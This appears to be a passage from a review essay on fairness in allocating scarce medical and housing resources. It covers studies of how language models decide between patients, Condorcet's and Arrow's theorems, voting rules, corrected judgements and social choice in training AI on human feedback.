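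Reasoning widened the gap. In the seven models tested both with and without it, reasoning raised the ratings of responsibility and increased the share of random decisions from 81.5% to 88.0%. Hosseini and colleagues then collected the written reasoning of five configurations. Of the 279 answers in which a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, 97% acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness. They conclude that the models apply a stable principle of equal treatment. However, they sorted these texts by keyword search, and the GPT models supplied explanations written for the reader, not their internal steps, so those explanations may not show what produced the choices.

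The prompt also had some influence here. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation instead of after earlier ones, the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64%, though this was still the most common answer. Medical context also affected some models' choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning always decided at random between smokers and non-smokers who needed a kidney or a lung cancer treatment, but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. In the hip scenario, smoking made surgery riskier, which is a reason to favor the non-smoker other than blame.

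These models fail the agreement test on this question, but it is harder to call them wrong. None of the eight principles that Persad and colleagues examined gives lower priority to people who caused their own illness, and many ethicists would agree with the models' choices. Hosseini and colleagues describe the difference without endorsing either side. They are concerned that when a model's output agrees that a patient is responsible for an illness, a doctor may expect the recommendation to reflect this and not notice that the model has applied a different rule.

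### Equal shares in rare diseases

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, looked at treatments for rare diseases, which can cost more than $2 million a dose and for which there is little evidence about who will benefit. They wrote 208 short cases, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. In one, a 35-year-old woman with a disease that stiffens her legs asks for an experimental gene therapy that might improve her mobility or permanently harm her. Agreeing puts her autonomy first, and refusing puts avoiding harm first. Other cases set those values, or the patient's benefit, against justice, meaning the fair use of scarce resources.

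Eleven models had to answer with a single letter: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3. These are mostly older than the models in the previous study. For each value, the researchers calculated

win rate = cases in which the model chose the action that favours the value / cases in which one of the actions favoured it.

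Justice had the highest win rate in every model, from 57% in Qwen3 to 70% in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Zhao and colleagues divided justice into need, equity, equal distribution and overall benefit, and found that most choices for justice favoured equal distribution. They warn that models that choose this way may give too little weight to how sick a patient is.

The researchers define equal distribution by whether an expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that refuses a $2 million treatment on those grounds lowers the chances of anyone whose disease is expensive to treat, while one that tosses a coin between two kidney patients gives them the same chance, although both results sound like a preference for equality.

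The study's other main claim is that models defer to whoever is making the decision. In three GPT models, the odds of choosing the action that favoured autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. But the researchers did not change only the decision-maker within a case. Of the GPT answers to cases involving justice, 324 came from cases with a committee, 27 from those with a medical team and six from those with an individual. Autonomy was therefore often set against justice, the strongest value, in committee cases, and against weaker values in the others. That could produce much of the difference even if the models ignored who was deciding.

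Zhao and colleagues have also not yet compared the models' preference for justice with human choices. They plan to put the cases to clinical ethicists and specialists, who might favour justice as often as the models do, especially since most of these cases describe committees with budgets. GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, wrote the first drafts of the cases, though six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked that the final versions were realistic. Each model answered each case once. The results are good evidence that 11 models share a preference for justice on these cases, but they cannot show that the preference is mistaken.

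### Housing for homeless people

Homeless services face a similar problem on a larger scale, since they must rank a long queue of people. Many providers in Los Angeles use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which scores a person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), people who scored 8 or more used to get priority, in order of score, for permanent housing with support services. Researchers and practitioners then found that white clients tended to score higher than others, and that the score did not measure vulnerability accurately.

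*Street-Level AI* (2025) and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) extend the study of language models to this field, with help from community organisations that deliver the services. Testing a model here requires a standard of comparison, and the official score, the VI-SPDAT, is a poor one. A model that agreed closely with it might have reproduced its bias, while disagreement could mean that the model was better or worse. Caseworkers' judgements are an alternative, but they can also be prejudiced, as the Seattle committee's were.

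Ranking a queue also demands more consistency than choosing between two patients. Suppose a model compares three people, two at a time, and picks whoever the prompt describes first, as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did in some kidney questions. If the prompts list Ann before Ben, Ben before Cara and Cara before Ann, the model will put each person ahead of one of the others, so nobody ranks first. A housing agency could produce a ranking by counting wins or breaking ties, but who got the next flat would depend on the order in which someone had typed the names.

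## Whether aggregated human judgement deserves trust

Designers who combine many people's judgements can defend doing so by claiming that a crowd tends to choose well, or that people are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not they choose well. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these the "wise crowd" and "procedural" justifications and points out a tension between them. Judging that a crowd chooses well requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd, but the procedural justification is meant to avoid imposing such a standard.

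### Whether many judges are more reliable than one

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a crowd's judgement in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that voters err independently and all have the same chance, above 50%, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

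If an odd number *n* of people vote and each is right with probability *p*, then

probability that the majority is right = the sum of *C*(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) for every *k* above *n*/2,

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* voters are right.

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
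| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The last column follows from the same formula. If people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, polling more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Which column applies to a vote on scarce organs depends on what it means for a value judgement to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem applies only if some fact makes one option correct independently of the vote. That fact could be a standard that a society has constructed for itself, rather than a moral truth that holds everywhere and always, as long as the standard existed before the vote. But if "right" only means "what most people choose", every majority is right by definition and the theorem adds nothing.

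Hospitals can check forecasts of survival but not judgements of value, so nobody can say whether people get those judgements right 60% or 45% of the time. People may also be answering different questions. In the kidney interviews, some participants thought about benefit and others about blame, and a majority made up of both groups is not a majority on either question.

Shared influences also weaken the argument. Suppose that 101 people judge cases from the same written summaries. Three-quarters of the summaries are clear, and each person judges those cases correctly 70% of the time. The rest are misleading, and each person judges those cases correctly only 30% of the time. Each person is therefore right 60% of the time overall, as in the middle column of the table. But the majority gets almost all the clear cases right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 75% of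 the time instead of 98%. Adding more people who read the same summaries would not raise its accuracy above 75%.

Secret ballots don't remove the problem, because people who never meet can still share evidence, a language or a prejudice. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption of independence "notoriously violated". They proved a version of the theorem that allows for shared influences, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. That is a reasonable defence of asking many people if misleading cases are uncommon, but most cases may be misleading when people judge disability. If Oregon's respondents overestimated how bad life in a wheelchair is because few had experienced it, interviewing 100,000 people instead of 1,001 would only have measured their mistake more precisely.

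### Whether a group can have a coherent ranking

Even when every judge has a sensible ranking, the group may not have one. Suppose that three patients need the same organ.

| Patient | Days to live without it | Years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| R | 200 | 15 | 4 |

Three judges rank three patients, P, Q and R, for one organ. The first goes by urgency and ranks them P, Q, R; the second goes by years of life gained and ranks them Q, R, P; and the third goes by waiting time and ranks them R, P, Q. Two judges prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so whoever gets the organ, a majority would rather have given it to someone else. If the judges vote on two patients and then put the winner against the remaining one, that remaining patient always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides who gets the organ.

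One person can run into the same difficulty when she ranks recipients separately by urgency, benefit and waiting time, then tries to combine the rankings. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik call combining values moral aggregation and combining people's views social aggregation. Replacing a crowd with a single wise judge removes the need for social aggregation but not for moral aggregation.

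In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles, and added two conditions that seem modest. If everyone prefers P to Q, the group must too, and the group's order of P and Q must depend only on how people rank those two. Only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet all these conditions.

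Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw the usual lesson that a rule must let other options affect the order of P and Q if it is to avoid a dictator. The Borda count, which the Pittsburgh system used, does this. Suppose that three of five judges prefer P to Q and two prefer Q to P, so P wins. Then patient S joins the list, with a claim like Q's but slightly weaker, and every judge ranks S just below Q. P now gets six points and Q gets seven, so the organ goes to Q, although no judge has changed their mind about P and Q or ranked S first.

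Conitzer and colleagues also show how much can depend on the choice of rule. In their example, 23 people rank three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

The Borda count puts Z first. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, puts X first. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, puts Y first. Each rule has respectable defenders, and a designer who had seen the ballots could make any of the three options win by choosing the rule.

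A composite score such as the one for lungs avoids cycles, because each patient gets a single number and the order of two patients doesn't depend on who else is waiting. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it, because the score doesn't start from people's rankings of the patients. Adding up numerical ratings from several judges also avoids cycles without making anyone a dictator, but only if a rating of 8 means the same strength of feeling from every judge. Designers could put everyone on one scale by counting each judge's favourite patient as 1 and least favourite as 0, but the problem of patient S would then return, since a new patient at the bottom of someone's list would change that person's other ratings. The lung exercise made each participant's weights add up to 100%, which gave participants equal influence however strong their convictions were.

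Baum adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade against anything else. If a system treats such a value as infinitely strong, one person can override everyone else, and two people with opposite values leave it with no answer. If it caps the value at a finite number, it misrepresents what the people who hold it believe. Scoring therefore avoids Arrow's theorem by relying on a comparison between people, and nobody knows how to check that comparison.

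The theorem shows that incoherence is possible, but not that it is common. The 28 majority votes in Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, for example, all fit a single ranking. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, proved that if the majority preferences in a fitted model always form such a ranking, many well-known voting rules can agree on the best option. This result is useful to designers who have first checked the ranking against real votes. Without that check, the model may hide cycles in people's actual majority preferences.

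### Whether a preference can settle what is right

Even a perfectly reliable and coherent survey would establish only what people prefer, not whether they are right to prefer it. Critics of the Seattle committee would hardly have withdrawn their objections if a poll had found that most people in Washington State favoured churchgoers. Treating a majority's preference as a reason to give one patient the organ and let another die requires a further moral premise. Baum repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences", in which case a system that follows those preferences faithfully will do harm.

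Defenders of voting can argue that it is a fair way to decide when people disagree about morals. Thoughtful people have long disagreed about how much urgency, youth and what people deserve should matter, and no argument has settled the question, but somebody must still decide who gets an available liver. If the designer's own moral theory decides, a patient who loses can ask why that person's opinion should bind him, and he has no reason to accept the answer that it is correct. After a fair vote, he can be told that his view counted as much as anyone else's, even if he dislikes the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that a very powerful AI should follow what humanity would want on reflection, wrote that its programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on combining human feedback,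 similarly presents AI alignment as a search for fair principles for including people's different values.

The doubts about Condorcet's theorem don't weaken this argument, because it doesn't depend on the majority being right. It does require that the people bound by the result had a say. Kidney patients had no particular say among the online workers in Freedman and colleagues' study, and the people who ate the food in Pittsburgh had none.

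Baum's main objection is that no procedure can be neutral from the start, because someone must decide who votes before anyone can vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. He concludes that asking society can reduce the extent to which designers impose their own views, but can't eliminate it. This leaves a weaker defence of voting than its supporters want, which is that a designer who holds a vote has to justify only its rules rather than a whole set of principles.

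### Rights as limits on any vote

If a vote gets its authority from treating people as equals, it can't consistently be used to deny some of them equal standing. Many people who would let the public choose the weight on waiting time would therefore not let it choose a weight on race. A hospital that found 90% support for favouring men would still have good reason to ignore it. Rights and anti-discrimination laws enforce such limits, as when the federal government rejected Oregon's plan over its treatment of disability. A right of this kind has to be a fixed limit, because enough voters on the other side could outweigh even a very large weight.

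Removing an attribute from the survey and the algorithm may not be enough to respect such a limit. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) points out that a postal code can stand in for race and wealth. The paper suggests comparing the chances of Black and white patients who are otherwise alike and correcting any difference. This check requires data on race, even though the ranking must not use race as a reason for priority.

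People also write the lists of rights, often by majority vote, so a critic can object that the limits are only older votes. This is partly true, but legislatures usually write such rules in general terms, before anyone knows which patients will compete for an organ. A person who thinks a rule has wronged her can also go to court, whereas she has no way to appeal against a survey result.

Laws against discrimination also don't determine how much five years on a waiting list should count, and people disagree about whether priority for the young is unfair to the old. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's early surveys found broad agreement that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, but participants disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependants. Because mental illness can legally count as a disability, a narrow majority for counting it against patients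 would not be enough to justify doing so.

### Correcting people's judgements

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to keep people's values but remove their mistakes. They describe a transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to choose who will receive a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. An AI trained on the surgeon's choices in hundreds of earlier comparisons could predict what he would decide if he were informed, impartial and thinking clearly. He would still make the decision, but if the prediction differed from his choice, he would have a reason to reconsider or to call a colleague.

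They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. For kidneys, they propose asking people which attributes should count, tidying the list, checking it with new participants and fitting a model to each person's choices between patients. Researchers would then estimate how far various errors had affected the answers:

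- for ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and measure how the choices change;
- for bias, they would hide attributes that people agree should not count, and look for indirect effects;
- for confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine attributes and see whether the same attribute suddenly matters more;
- for framing, they would change the wording or the order of the cases.

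Suppose that 70% of people pass over a former heavy drinker without knowing his prognosis, but only 40% do so after reading that such patients do as well as anyone else. The corrected model would use the 40%. To test the model, researchers could use it to predict how the uninformed people will answer after reading the same facts, then give them the facts and ask again. This would be a direct but limited way to run the reflection test.

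Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the method "artificial improved democracy". They claim that a corrected judgement is evidence of what is right, not that it is right by definition. When they wrote, they had not tested all the corrections, and they warned that the research would be difficult and imperfect.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. The list of errors includes excessive emotion, and the urge behind the rule of rescue is emotional. A designer who treats that urge as a distortion will remove it, and may end up with something like Oregon's first list, while one who treats it as a moral conviction will keep it. Both could say they were only correcting errors. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, and whether someone could use corrections to remove inconvenient answers.

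Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. He mentions the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Most people would prefer the view he presumably held before that reasoning. Designers would also have to choose whether the imagined reflection happens alone or in a group, and when it stops.

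Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that they apply people's own standards, not the designers'. People often accuse their opponents of ignorance and bias, so they already accept that these are faults. This answer works well for factual ignorance, because a person who learns a relevant fact can usually say that it changed her mind and that she is glad to know it. It works less well for the other errors. People oppose bias but disagree about what counts as bias. Some would call favouring parents a bias, while others would call it concern for children. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that editing the list of attributes requires assumptions and can let bias in. They also say that confusion may be hard to tell apart from a sensible response to context. A person might give dependants more weight when she sees nine attributes than when she sees three because she is overwhelmed, or because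 one of the six extra attributes makes dependants matter more.

### Whose judgement to use

Baum divides the designers' choices into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, because the way the AI made them would depend on how the designers had already made them.

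The choice of group can change the result considerably. In the lung exercise, hospital professionals and the general public ranked urgency and survival in opposite orders. Lay people have a claim to be heard because they pay for public hospitals and, as Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues note, because they supply the organs. Patients know what it is like to wait, but they have an interest in the attributes that would move them up the list. Professionals understand what a weight will do in practice, although Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg caution that expert committees often have different values from the community they serve. Ethicists are trained to notice contradictions, but they disagree about the principles.

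One might give the decision to whichever group judges best. A majority of three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time will be correct about 90% of the time. That is better than a majority of 11 lay people who are each right 60% of the time, but worse than a majority of 101, unless shared influences hold the crowd's accuracy down to 75%, as in the earlier example. These calculations are useful only if somebody can measure how often each group is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may judge better than others, but objects that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so people left out of the decision could rightly complain of being ruled by those chosen. His objection is much stronger for judgements about value than for forecasts of survival, which doctors can check.

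Some of those affected can't take part. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that others may have to speak for small children. Surveys that rely on volunteers can also be manipulated, because organised groups can complete them in large numbers. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers the danger of manipulation serious enough to be a possible reason for using something other than society's combined views.

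How values are measured can matter as much as whose values count. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The yearly rate ranged from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Some of the variation came from asking about different things, such as money or health, but much of it seemed to come from the method. A discount rate of 5% a year would reduce one patient's gain of 40 years to about 17 and another's gain of eight years to about 6.5, so the first patient's advantage would fall from five to one to less than three to one. People's answers also vary from day to day, so even a single method may not find a settled view.

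Conitzer and colleagues apply these questions to language models. Developers commonly train such models by asking people which of two responses is better, fitting a reward model to the answers, and training the language model to score well on it. This treats everyone's answers as noisy reflections of one standard. When people disagree about values, fitting the reward model combines their values by a rule that nobody chose openly. In some standard versions, that rule amounts to a Borda count, so near-copies of a response could affect the outcome as patient S did.

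They propose making the rule explicit. Several people could rank the same responses, and a chosen voting rule would combine the rankings before training. Alternatively, developers could model how different kinds of people would rate a response and combine the predictions for a representative sample. They also consider building separate systems for groups that disagree. That wouldn't work for a national organ waiting list, where the groups want the same organ to go to different patients.

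### Principles, panels and lotteries

Designers can avoid a vote by writing down principles and defending them, but the lists that seem most reasonable are the hardest to program. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of medical ethics, where the standard principles are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. All four sound right, but each can override the others and none has a set weight. Writing down principles therefore works best for excluding attributes and setting the objective, and someone still has to choose the weights.

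A deliberating panel could choose them. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on selecting citizens' assemblies that represent a whole population. Members could hear from doctors and patients before deciding. Discussion makes people's judgements less independent, because they end up relying on the same evidence, but it can also make each person better informed. If it raised each member's chance of being right from 45% to 60%, and their remaining errors were independent, a panel of 101 would be right 98% of the time instead of 16%. According to the *Jury Theorems* entry, discussion should help in most cases, but groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

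Panels also avoid some of the objections to computer-corrected judgements. Their members actually learn the facts and reconsider, so nobody has to predict what they would have thought, and they can dispute a claim that one of their convictions is a bias. However, panels are expensive, and the choice of experts who address them can steer the result. Hospital ethics committees already suffer from short meetings and from members who listen to some colleagues more than others. If panel members still disagree at the end, they will have to vote, and they could end up in the same cycle as the three judges.

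A lottery can break that cycle. If P, Q and R each have a one-in-three chance, nobody gains by controlling the order of the votes, and no official has to declare one patient's life more important than another's. Designers could also make the chances follow opinion, for example by drawing one voter at random and using that voter's first choice. Conitzer and colleagues note that a large literature covers voting rules that produce probabilities instead of a single winner.

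A lottery ignores how much each patient would gain, so a more modest use is to draw lots only when patients' claims are nearly equal. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's survey also lets participants flip a coin, and a hospital could use such answers to decide how close two patients' rankings must be before it draws lots instead. The hospital would then have to justify that threshold to a patient who ranked slightly higher but lost the draw.
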